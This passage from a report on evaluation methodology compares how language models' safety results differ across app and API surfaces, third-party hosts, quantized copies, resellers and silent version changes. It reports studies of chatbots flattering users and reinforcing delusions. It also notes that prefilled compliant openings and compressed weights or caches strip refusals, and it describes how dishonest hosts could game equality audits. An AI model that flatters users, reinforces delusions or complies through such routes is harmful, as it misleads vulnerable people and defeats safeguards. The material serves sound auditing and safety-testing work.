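The 3.4-point difference therefore measures how badly an API score predicts an app score, but not the effect of the app's safeguards, because an unknown part of it may come from the API and the app running different weights.

### Sycophancy and delusions

Long conversations are harder to compare than single questions, because each user message depends on the model's last answer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by having another model, Kimi K2, play a trusting and suggestible user. Each conversation opened with one of 14 messages on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, hidden signals in everyday noise, or the beginnings of mania. The researchers ran each opening for 20 turns with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, once in ChatGPT and once through the API, which made 56 conversations.

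In ChatGPT, research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand. Two assistants graded every reply for four negative behaviors (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushback, de-escalation, redirection and referral to outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and a reply could contain several instances. The table gives the average total per turn.

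| Model and surface | Negative behaviors | Positive behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT, and through the API it almost never referred the user to help. GPT-5 did slightly worse in ChatGPT, but with 14 conversations per condition, neither of its differences between the API and ChatGPT is clearly more than chance. Results from both support the conclusion that GPT-5 was an improvement, though negative behavior fell by a factor of about 6.5 through the API and 3.3 in ChatGPT.

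According to OpenAI's documentation, the API name the team used for GPT-5 pointed to the snapshot then in ChatGPT. If so, the weights were the same, although Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that ChatGPT's router also worked through the API. Their API requests also went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, which further complicates the comparison. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) stopped using OpenRouter for *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* after its scores differed from direct-access scores by up to 10 points out of 100. The same GPT-5 API name had also given very different results in August, so the comparison applies to little beyond October 2025.

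Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used single messages and a far larger sample. They collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One part of the study used 1,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault. GPT-4o graded the models' replies for three kinds of sycophancy: validating the user, softening criticism, and accepting the user's framing of events. To measure a fourth kind, moral sycophancy, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of posts that told the same conflict from opposite sides, and counted how often a model cleared both narrators. They sent each prompt three times to the app and once to each API setting.

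| Model | Sycophantic responses, API | Sycophantic responses, app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These figures pool all four kinds. DeepSeek's reversal comes from moral sycophancy, which occurred in 43.0% of pairs in the app and 82.3% through the API, the largest difference in the study. But DeepSeek's app softened criticism slightly more often than its API did, so the direction of the difference depends on the behavior even for one model.

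The main differences are unlikely to be due to random sampling. When Klem and Peters analyzed the three app runs separately, all three led to the same conclusion in 15 of 16 comparisons. The conclusions also held when they set the API's randomness to zero for the three models that allowed it.

Their explanations are less well supported. They suggest that instructions to be warm and supportive make apps more sycophantic, which is plausible, but they had no way to test it. For DeepSeek, they suggest that Chinese norms of social harmony may favor consistent moral judgments. If those norms had shaped the weights, they should affect both the app and the API, so they don't explain the gap unless DeepSeek added something to the app alone. A different system prompt or model version would explain the result equally well.

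A higher score also doesn't always mean a worse answer, since softening criticism can be ordinary politeness. Moral sycophancy is the clearest failure of the four because the model gives two incompatible verdicts on the same quarrel.

### Refusals and sensitive questions

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked whether companies filter sensitive material more heavily in their web apps than in their APIs. In one week of October 2025, they sent 100 statements and questions to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash through both. Twenty each covered religion, politics, hate speech, and sexuality and gender, and the other 20 covered other offensive topics such as violence, drugs and crime. They concluded that the web apps consistently moderate more, but their data support a weaker claim.

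The size of the difference depends almost entirely on who judged the answers. GPT-4o rated the web answer as more moderated in 18 of 100 pairs for each model, and the API answer as more moderated in 9 pairs for Gemini and 13 for ChatGPT. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated ChatGPT's web answer as more moderated in 78 pairs and its API answer in 5. Two of the researchers, judging together, rated the web answer as more moderated in 3 pairs for ChatGPT and 6 for Gemini, and the API answer in 1 and 4.

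A separate classifier labelled 86% of ChatGPT's web answers as moderated, compared with 26% of its API answers. For Gemini the pattern was reversed, with 78% on the web and 89% through the API. For each model, the interface with longer answers also had more labelled as moderated, so length may have influenced the classifier.

The results also varied by topic. GPT-4o judged Gemini's website to be much stricter than its API on sexuality, but less strict on the group that included violence, drugs and crime. The researchers collected only one answer per prompt from each surface, so they could not tell differences between surfaces from ordinary variation between runs. An API can also have filters of its own. When the researchers tried to use Gemini as another judge, its API blocked every request to assess moderation on safety grounds.

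In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) measured variation between runs. They put 401 questions from BBQ and from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, to GPT-5.3 Instant through ChatGPT without logging in and through the API alias gpt-5.3-chat-latest. On each route, they ran every question three times with web search on and three times with it off, which gave 4,812 responses in total.

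| Benchmark and setting | Accuracy, API | Accuracy, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no search | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, with search | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, no search | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, with search | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Search lowered accuracy everywhere, but on SafetyBench it lowered the API's accuracy so much that ChatGPT scored higher. ChatGPT has had browsing on by default, while many API requests do not use it, so a tester who switches between the two and keeps the default settings also changes whether the model uses search.

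Answers from the API and ChatGPT differed more often than repeated answers from either one. On SafetyBench without search, answers differed 10.3% of the time between the API and ChatGPT, compared with 4.3% between API runs and 8.2% between ChatGPT runs. If a tester ran the benchmark once on each, most of the differences could therefore have come from run-to-run variation. The whole study produced only six refusals, too few to compare. They came from four questions, three of which were refused in only one run of three.

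Scarso and colleagues found the most extreme contrast using a single question. They asked chatbots to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of an argument that presents migration as a genetic threat to ethnic groups. Mainstream evolutionary biology rejects this argument. All the models gave sensible ratings to two control statements, one well established and one refuted, so a high score for the migration argument did not reflect general ignorance about evolution.

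In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave the argument 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In February 2026, the API score was 75.0, but the web average had fallen to 5.5. Of the 15 web answers, 13 were a bare zero and the other two were 40 and 42, which suggests something less orderly than a repair to the public version. In one run, the model answered 40 and then added a zero. The slower Grok variants gave moderate scores on the web and no zeros.

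Other models differed in the opposite direction. In February, Gemini 3 Pro gave the argument 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. Neither the API nor the web consistently produced more refusals. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to score the claim in all 15 web runs but gave it 25 every time through the API. GPT-5.1 Chat refused only through the API, in 6 of 20 runs in November and 3 of 20 in February.

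### Whether the app is safer

These results show that the app is not always safer than the API. GPT-4o reinforced delusions less in ChatGPT than through the API, but Claude and Gemini were more sycophantic in their apps. So a developer who cites the app's additional guardrails in response to an API finding still needs test results from the app to support that response.

Two studies of the same model on the same benchmark found opposite differences between ChatGPT and the API. Wang and colleagues found GPT-5.3 Instant 2.5 points more accurate on BBQ in ChatGPT than through the API, while Encarnación and colleagues found it 2.8 points less accurate in ChatGPT with search off. Both teams called the same API alias, but Wang's team used Enterprise accounts and a random sample of questions, whereas Encarnación's team stayed logged out and drew equally from each category of bias. The 2.8-point gap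 also falls just short of statistical significance, so chance may be part of the explanation.

The disagreement about moral sycophancy is harder to dismiss. Klem and Peters found it 24.2 points more common in ChatGPT-5.3's app than through the API. On a smaller set of pairs from the same source, Wang and colleagues found it three points less common in the app for GPT-5.3 Instant. The results differ possibly because Klem and Peters required a verdict without explanation. Account types and dates may also have differed. Readers need these details as much as the model's name to interpret a finding about "ChatGPT".

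These studies offer the least evidence on the most dangerous requests. None of them measured how much usable help the app and the API each give with weapons or hacking, for which companies have built dedicated classifiers. An app could be stricter than the API about pathogens but more flattering about a family quarrel. Steel and colleagues found ChatGPT's app safer than the API, but on different models.

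### Choosing the surface for a claim

The right surface depends on what the tester wants to conclude.

| Claim | Where to test it |
|---|---|
| The public gets harmful answers from a chatbot | The app, with the plan and default tools that most users have |
| An app protects minors | The app, with an account that the company treats as under 18 |
| A model has a dangerous ability | The API, with as few safeguards as the developer permits |
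| A company's product built on a model is unsafe | That product, or the API with the product's system prompt and tools |
| A newly announced restriction works | Every surface that offers the restricted feature |
| A developer's published score is wrong | The surface and settings that the developer used |

An API test can support a claim about what the public encounters if the tester also shows that the app responds similarly to a sample of the same prompts. Without that step, the finding still applies to developers and their customers, who reach the model through the API. A harmful answer from the API is a failure for those users even if ChatGPT would have blocked it.

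In the app, success is stronger evidence about ability than failure. A correct answer to a dangerous question shows that the system has the ability, although a search tool or another model may have supplied the answer. A refusal, however, may come only from a filter. Using the API removes some of these complications, but filters and account restrictions can still affect API requests.

### What app testing costs

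Consumer apps are slow to test. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries per three hours and paused for two hours after hitting a rate limit. At that rate, a single account running continuously would need about six days to send one system's prompts five times. Because testing was this slow, they cut the six general benchmarks from 28,659 questions to 858. They also had to write separate software for different sites, log in by hand, and enter prompts without pasting, because one site turned long pasted prompts into file attachments.

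Automating the consumer app may not work at all. Lipphardt and colleagues tried it, but the site blocked them with a notice about protection against attacks, so they entered their prompts by hand. Scarso and colleagues also worked manually. Wang and colleagues warn that terms of service may restrict browser automation even for research, so testers who use it face legal risk and could lose their accounts. Klem and Peters, like Wang and colleagues, have released their automation software for others to build on, but a website redesign can break it.

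The larger problem is that testers can't return to a fixed version in an app. In late 2025, Grok 4's average score for the pseudo-scientific claim rose from 33.2 to 71.0 on the web within two weeks, while its API average stayed at 24.8. App access can also end before API access. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT for February 13, 2026, without changing the API at that time. After that date, nobody could repeat the GPT-4o conversations that Kirgis and colleagues had held in ChatGPT.

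A cheaper design is to run the whole test through the API and repeat a random sample of the prompts in the app at the same time, several times each. The sample must still be large enough to detect a difference. Encarnación and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 197 questions per benchmark to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference in accuracy.

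## Testing a model served by another company

Companies other than a model's developer sometimes run it. Customers can get GPT-6 Astra from Amazon as well as from OpenAI, and anyone with enough hardware can download the weights of a Llama or Qwen model and sell access to it. When a tester gets a harmful answer through another host, the cause may be the developer's weights or something the host changed.

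Closed and open-weight models raise this problem in different ways. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and supplies them to selected clouds, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. A host can then compress or retrain the published weights, or add its own software.

### Who runs which safeguard

A model keeps its refusal training when another company serves it, because that training is in the weights. Classifiers, system prompts and account bans are separate from the model, so someone has to apply them for each host's customers.

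When Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure or Google's Vertex AI sells another company's closed model, the developer remains responsible for the weights and the cloud provider controls the connection to the customer. The provider may run the developer's classifiers, run its own filters, or leave filtering to the customer. A test report that says only "Claude on Bedrock" therefore doesn't identify which filters were used. A tester has to check the provider's documentation for the specific model and whether the account used the default settings.

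Responsibility for account enforcement can also shift. OpenAI told the UK AI Security Institute that anyone developing a jailbreak would eventually lose their account, but that requires someone to watch for a series of suspicious requests. When a cloud company serves the model, the customer's account is with that company, and the developer may not see the requests.

A model's apparent caution can also come partly from the access route. *RefusalBench* (2026), which compares how models respond to biological research prompts, interprets the refusals of Anthropic's models this way. Nearly all the strict refusals carried the same reason code, "safety_policy", which suggests a standard response rather than the model judging each prompt. If so, the same weights might refuse less often on a host without the check that triggers this response.

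The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall a copy that someone has downloaded or make a host run a filter. Meta publishes a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard, but it protects only users whose host chooses to run it.

| Safeguard | Closed model on a cloud | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Developer | Developer, unless someone has altered the weights |
| System prompt | Customer, and possibly the cloud | Host or customer |
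| Input and output filters | Developer, cloud or customer, depending on the service | Host or customer, if anyone |
| Account bans | Mainly the cloud | Host, or nobody if users run the weights themselves |

These differences affect how to judge a developer's reply. Suppose a tester gets unsafe answers from a closed model on a cloud service that the developer chose as a sales channel. If the developer replies that its own API has more safeguards, it concedes that some of its customers lack them. The developer of an open-weight model can fairly say it did not choose the host's settings. But it published the weights knowing that people would run them without filters, so any claim that the model is safe should hold for the weights alone.

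### Templates, prompts and serving software

A chat template turns a conversation into a single text for the language model, with markers that show where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's reply begin. If a host uses a different template from the one used in training, the model receives the same request in an unfamiliar format. Even the correct template can produce different text on different days. Llama's template contains a date, which Kaya (2026) held constant in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* to keep test runs comparable.

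A host may also let customers write the opening words of the model's reply. Whether the model refuses depends heavily on those first few words, so a customer who supplies a compliant opening can often avoid a refusal. Two hosts serving identical weights could therefore differ in how easy the model is to misuse because only one offers this option.

The inference engine, the software that loads the weights and generates text, can also affect test scores. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) counted 200 inference engines and compared five with a reference implementation, using the same weights, prompts, settings and type of graphics chip. The largest gap was on school mathematics problems, where a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 78.5% with the reference implementation and 61.9% with an engine called Ollama.

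Pape and colleagues found that one small model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 percentage points between inference engines, the software that runs a model. The figure may not be typical of other models, but it shows that a host can change a safety result without changing the model's weights. They traced the differences to shortcuts that speed up processing and to the engines' default rules for adjusting word probabilities. They also searched 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that researchers rarely report which engine they used.

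### What compression does to refusals

Large models are expensive to run, so many hosts quantize them, storing each weight in fewer than the usual 16 bits. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of 16 values, which cuts the model to about a quarter of its size and usually leaves its abilities almost intact.

Findings differ on how quantization affects safety. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every quantization technique it covers made models less safe. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) reports a less regular pattern, in which Mistral lost more safety than Llama at 2 bits, but Llama lost more with some 4-bit methods.

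*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether ordinary quality checks would show a host that compression had made a model less safe. The study covered 51 versions of six models, none much larger than 7 billion parameters. Eleven versions used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods of 4-bit compression. In seven of those, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8.5, so a host that checked only quality would have approved the copy.

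Kaya found shifts in both directions among three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. When given the compliant opening of a response, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from the original's 45.0%. The third model showed no significant change.

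Llama's lower figure does not mean that compression made it safer. The 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so it had become warier of a style of writing. (This comparison was exploratory.)

To find out why the two models shifted in opposite directions, Kaya made copies with changes of the same size but in a different pattern, by shuffling the rounding errors among nearby weights or replacing them with random noise. On average, these copies behaved almost like the originals. Scaling up the real errors made the shifts larger, and reversing the errors shifted both models the other way, though neither reversal was statistically significant alone. The direction of each shift therefore seems to depend on the exact pattern of rounding errors. Nothing measured in the study predicts which copies will shift, so testers can infer little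 about one 4-bit copy from a result for another.

In tests of Llama 3.2 3B, Kadadekar's GPTQ copy refused 20.9 percentage points fewer direct harmful requests than the original, while Kaya's GPTQ copy complied with 5.2 points fewer jailbreaks. The studies used different prompts and made their copies with different software, so both results can be right. A host that discloses only "4-bit GPTQ" has therefore not given a tester enough information to predict how the model will behave. In both studies, Q4_K_M, a format common on personal computers, changed refusals little.

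One harmful answer from a host and one refusal from the original weights are especially poor evidence that compression made the model less safe. Kaya's 8-bit copies got a different verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts, some changing from refusal to compliance and some the other way, but the overall compliance rate did not change significantly.

A host can also leave the weights unchanged and compress the key-value cache, where the model stores intermediate results for the text so far while generating a reply. This cache takes up a lot of memory in long conversations, so hosts often store it at lower precision. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models with compressed caches and counted how many of the models' original refusals turned into compliance.

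| Model | Cache precision | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 bits | 90.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 bits | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | 91.8% |

Mistral's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed at 4 bits, so a standard quality check would have missed the loss. The problem also appeared in vLLM, a widely used inference engine, where Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit cache format and 7.1% with a more precise one.

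This measure ignores answers that change from compliance to refusal, so random variation alone would produce some apparent losses. But in a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit values, Qwen lost only 0.2%, which suggests that little of the 7.1% is noise. Such losses are awkward for testers because a host could still truthfully say it serves the developer's exact weights.

### Resellers that may serve another model

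The most drastic change a host can make is to sell one model under another's name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers, which offer models such as GPT-5 at lower prices or in countries where the developers do not sell them. The study identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. It excluded documented channels such as Azure, so its findings do not apply to the major clouds.

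Zhang and colleagues examined 24 endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a particular model) at three resellers. They used a fingerprinting method that sends selected questions and compares the replies with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, including two sold as GPT-5 that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model. In tests on endpoints the team had set up itself, the method wrongly flagged correctly labeled ones 3% of the time, so error alone is unlikely to explain eleven failures. Cost-cutting doesn't seem to explain every mismatch, since one endpoint sold as GPT-5 mini matched the larger GPT-5.

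The safety results were inconsistent. On one jailbreak, the official version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 out of 1, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. On another jailbreak, GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 through the official API, a difference too small to mean much.

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 83.8% through the official API. The resellers may have served the right model with the wrong settings, or the fingerprint check may have missed a substitution. A weaker system can also score as less harmful because its harmful answers are less useful. A developer who learns that a critical study used a reseller therefore has good reason to ask that it be repeated through an official route, whether the study overstated or understated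 the harm.

### Comparing a host with the published weights

With an open-weight model, a tester can run the published weights and check whether the host's replies look as if they came from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. Their motive was partly that public benchmarks such as Stanford's HELM evaluate models through outside hosts, so a score may describe the host's version instead of the developer's. The test works as follows:

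1. Choose a set of prompts and fix the settings, such as the maximum length of replies and the randomness of word choice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage.
2. Run the published weights and collect several replies to each prompt, for example ten. Collect the same number from the host.
3. Measure how similar pairs of replies to the same prompt are, by counting the positions at which both have the same character.
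4. Calculate the distance between the two sets. Add the average similarity among the reference replies to the average similarity among the host's replies, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two sets.
5. Mix all the replies together, divide them at random into two new sets, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times.
6. Count how often a random division gives a distance at least as large as the real one. If that happens in fewer than, say, 1% of cases, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

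Suppose pairs of reference replies match at 30% of positions, pairs of host replies at 34%, and mixed pairs at 25%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.14. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. The random divisions show how far the distance can be from zero by chance.

In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of attempts. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies in summer 2024. Because hosts might run the weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Eleven of the 31 did. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity had the most flagged endpoints, and Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

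Azure and Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication. The findings are more than two years old and do not show what any of these companies serves today.

A host can notice this test because it sends the same unusual prompt ten times. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by using ordinary user questions and sending each one only once. For every prompt, the tester generates 100 replies with the published weights. The tester scores these replies and the host's reply by how far down the published model's list of likely next words each reply's words fall, then ranks the host's reply among the 100. If the host runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 prompts,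 the positions should be spread evenly, and a cluster at one end indicates a different model.

Zhu and colleagues tested how well this works when a host substitutes anywhere from none to all of its replies. Averaged over that range, the chance of detecting a 4-bit copy was between 39% and 64%, depending on the model. For 8-bit copies it was between 5% and 13%, and false alarms alone would produce about 5%. Hidden system prompts designed to jailbreak the model were much easier to detect, at 86% to 90% on average.

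The differences these tests detect can be trivial. When Zhu and colleagues ran Gao, Liang and Guestrin's older test on Hugging Face's version of Mistral 7B, it flagged the endpoint every time because a missing space at the start of each reply shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

### Hosts that try to pass

A dishonest host can also adapt to the tests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined several ways of doing so in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. A host could recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. It could also use the real model for most requests and a cheaper one for the rest. When 8-bit copies of Llama supplied a fifth of the replies, the test based on distances flagged the host about as often as it would wrongly flag an honest one.

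Simpler checks did no better. Asking a model what it is revealed its family but not its size or compression, and a system prompt could often make it output the name of a different model. Setting the randomness to zero and comparing replies also failed, because none of 100 replies matched exactly between the hosts and the researchers' own copies of the models.

Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to each word are a stronger signal. But the host has to reveal these probabilities, and the tester needs the model's weights to calculate what they should be.

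*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), published in October, tests for occasional substitution of one model for another. Honest hosts also differ from each other, because each chooses its own settings for randomness and repetition and may add a system prompt. These choices tend to make all of a host's replies slightly more or less probable under the published model, whereas a substitute model produces a few replies that stand out.

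The test scores how surprising each reply is, adjusts the assumed randomness setting until the batch's scores are centered, and counts the replies whose scores are still extreme. It flags the host if that count is higher than the published model produces under a range of acceptable settings.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that they judged honest, serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. An audit took 200 requests, less than $0.16 in API charges and a few minutes on a graphics chip. When another model supplied 10% of the replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. When their thresholds allowed for the same range of honest settings, the two older tests never detected a 10% substitution in short replies.

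The label "honest" is based on the hosts' own disclosures and a brief check of their settings, so the false-alarm rates could include some correct alarms. The test also missed the previous version of Qwen, served from the developer's own platform, almost every time the replies were long.

More important for safety, API-TAIL counts much of the compression that can alter refusals as acceptable, including 4-bit weights. Eight other endpoints openly served 4-bit weights, and each passed at least 98% of audits with short replies. With long replies, the test flagged the five Gemma endpoints in this group between 2% and 53% of the time, and the three Qwen endpoints almost never. Passing is therefore good evidence that a host has not swapped in another model family, but it doesn't show that the host's copy refuses what the original would.

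### Closed models and hardware attestation

These methods are hard to use on closed models. The rank-based test, API-TAIL and a check of word probabilities all need the model's weights to score replies. A tester checking whether a cloud provider's GPT-6 Astra matches the model in OpenAI's system card doesn't have those weights.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test needs only replies, so it can compare two endpoints for the same closed model. Zhang and colleagues used it this way, treating the developers' own APIs as the reference. Such a comparison can show that a cloud and the developer serve different text, but not which one matches the version in the safety document, because the developer's API may have its own filters, hidden instructions and recent changes. (A tester can also compare an endpoint with its own past replies, which is a way to detect updates.)

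Hardware attestation could close this gap. Some processors, including recent Nvidia graphics chips, can run software in a protected area that the host cannot secretly alter. The chip then issues a signed statement of what it has loaded, which a user can compare with a published hash, a short code computed from the weights and software. In principle, the developer of a closed model could publish this hash without releasing the weights.

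Cai and colleagues measured how attestation affects performance, using a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, attestation reduced total output by 2.9% and increased the wait for the first word by 16%. With a single request, it reduced output by 15.4%. The loss in output is small for a busy host, so the main obstacles are that the host has to agree to offer attestation, the software has to be open to inspection, and users have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Attestation also covers only what runs inside the protected area, so a filter on another server could still change the answer.

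### Why different text may be equally safe

A statistical test can detect that a host's replies differ from the original model's without showing that they are more dangerous. The missing space in Mistral's replies is an extreme example. Gao and colleagues compared the distances they measured with accuracy on programming tasks and found that distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. They did not test harmful requests.

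The opposite error is also possible, because a change that looks negligible can affect refusals. When Kaya applied rounding errors of half the normal size to Llama-3.2-3B, the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed, but the share of jailbreaks it complied with fell by 5.8 percentage points.

A host whose model refuses more prompts may just be turning away more legitimate users. In *RefusalBench*, the model that best distinguished dangerous biology prompts from harmless ones ranked only seventh in overall refusals.

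The most direct approach is a matched re-test that changes only the host. The tester sends the safety prompts themselves, along with some harmless ones of similar style, to both the host's version and the published weights. The tester should also run the published weights repeatedly, because a difference is meaningful only if it exceeds their ordinary variation. If the host's version gives more harmful answers than the published weights, the host's changes are the likely cause. If both give harmful answers at the same rate, the developer cannot blame the host. If the host's version refuses and the published weights comply, the host may be running a filter, and the developer should not cite the refusals as evidence that its model is safe.

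## When a model changes under the same name

Even on one host and one surface, a model name can refer to different systems at different times. The provider may move the name to new weights, rewrite the system prompt, change the router, or introduce a server fault. Companies have admitted to each of these.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The two versions of GPT-4 gave very different results:

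| Test of GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly said whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answered sensitive questions directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Answered the same questions inside a popular jailbreak | 78.0% | 31.0% |
| Gave an opinion on survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Wrote code that passed once extra text was removed | 52.0% | 70.0% |

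Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. A model acquires most of its abilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat for an update. Developers then shape how the model responds through cheaper fine-tuning, which they redo regularly.

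Two of the tests were open to this objection. The first version of the study counted code as a failure if the model wrapped it in formatting marks, which the June version of the model did. The mathematics test contained only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", and they concluded that both were guessing.

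Chen and colleagues later used equal numbers of primes and composites, and the drop from 84.0% to 51.1% comes from that balanced set. This result is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's because they had excluded composites with a factor below 30. Random composites are often even or divisible by 5, and the March version caught these when it worked through the problem. The June version skipped the steps despite an instruction to think step by step, and its answers averaged 3.9 characters. When Chen and colleagues asked for only a yes or no, the March version scored 59.6%, so most of its advantage came from writing out steps.

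The objection matters for claims about dangerous abilities, because a lower score after an update may reflect only a change in how the model tends to respond, not in what it can do. It matters less for refusals, because there the tester is measuring the behavior itself. A user who asked GPT-4 a sensitive question in June really was less likely to get an answer. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said it is very hard to tell in general whether either model was improving or declining.

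Chen and colleagues compared the March and June versions, which OpenAI offered as separate snapshots that a customer could tell apart. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) incorrectly cites their study as an example of a model changing without a new version.

### New weights behind an old name

An alias is the most predictable way for a name to end up referring to a different model. OpenAI's chat-latest alias follows the fast "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Chat Latest* tells customers to expect regular updates to the snapshot behind it. OpenAI recorded one update in its changelog on August 6, 2026, and another on October 7. The October entry ties the alias to the model for several paid plans, so the alias may not match what free users get. Customers can't stay on an older version, because OpenAI's *chat-latest* lists no dated snapshot behind the alias.

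A model name that includes a date can still be redirected to a different version. On May 6, 2025, Kilpatrick (2025) announced in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that Google's version dated 03-25 now pointed to the version dated 05-06. Customers got the improved model without doing anything, but a tester who recorded the 03-25 name in April and used it again in late May could have been testing different weights.

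Google announced that switch, but developers could not tell whether it had taken effect for them. One wrote in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) that a day later the responses still carried the 03-25 label and seemed to come from the older model. The label belonged to a free experimental version, which the announcement may not have covered. Another developer, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, believed that Google had redirected the name everywhere except on Vertex AI. Neither report is confirmed. According to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, Google later redirected the 05-06 name as well, to gemini-2.5-pro.

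In a consumer app, new weights can come and go within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable for the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering:

- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI begins to release the new version, and finishes on Friday.
- Sunday, April 27: Late at night, it changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
- Monday, April 28: It starts to restore the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours.

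Someone who tested "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT on Wednesday, Saturday and Monday morning of that week could have used three different systems. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company's standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had good results, though some expert testers felt that the behavior was slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, so their results would not have contradicted an outside tester who found the problem.

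In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its reasoning model o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. Anyone who reported harmful answers from o4-mini that week may have been right, even if nobody could reproduce them a week later.

### New instructions for the same weights

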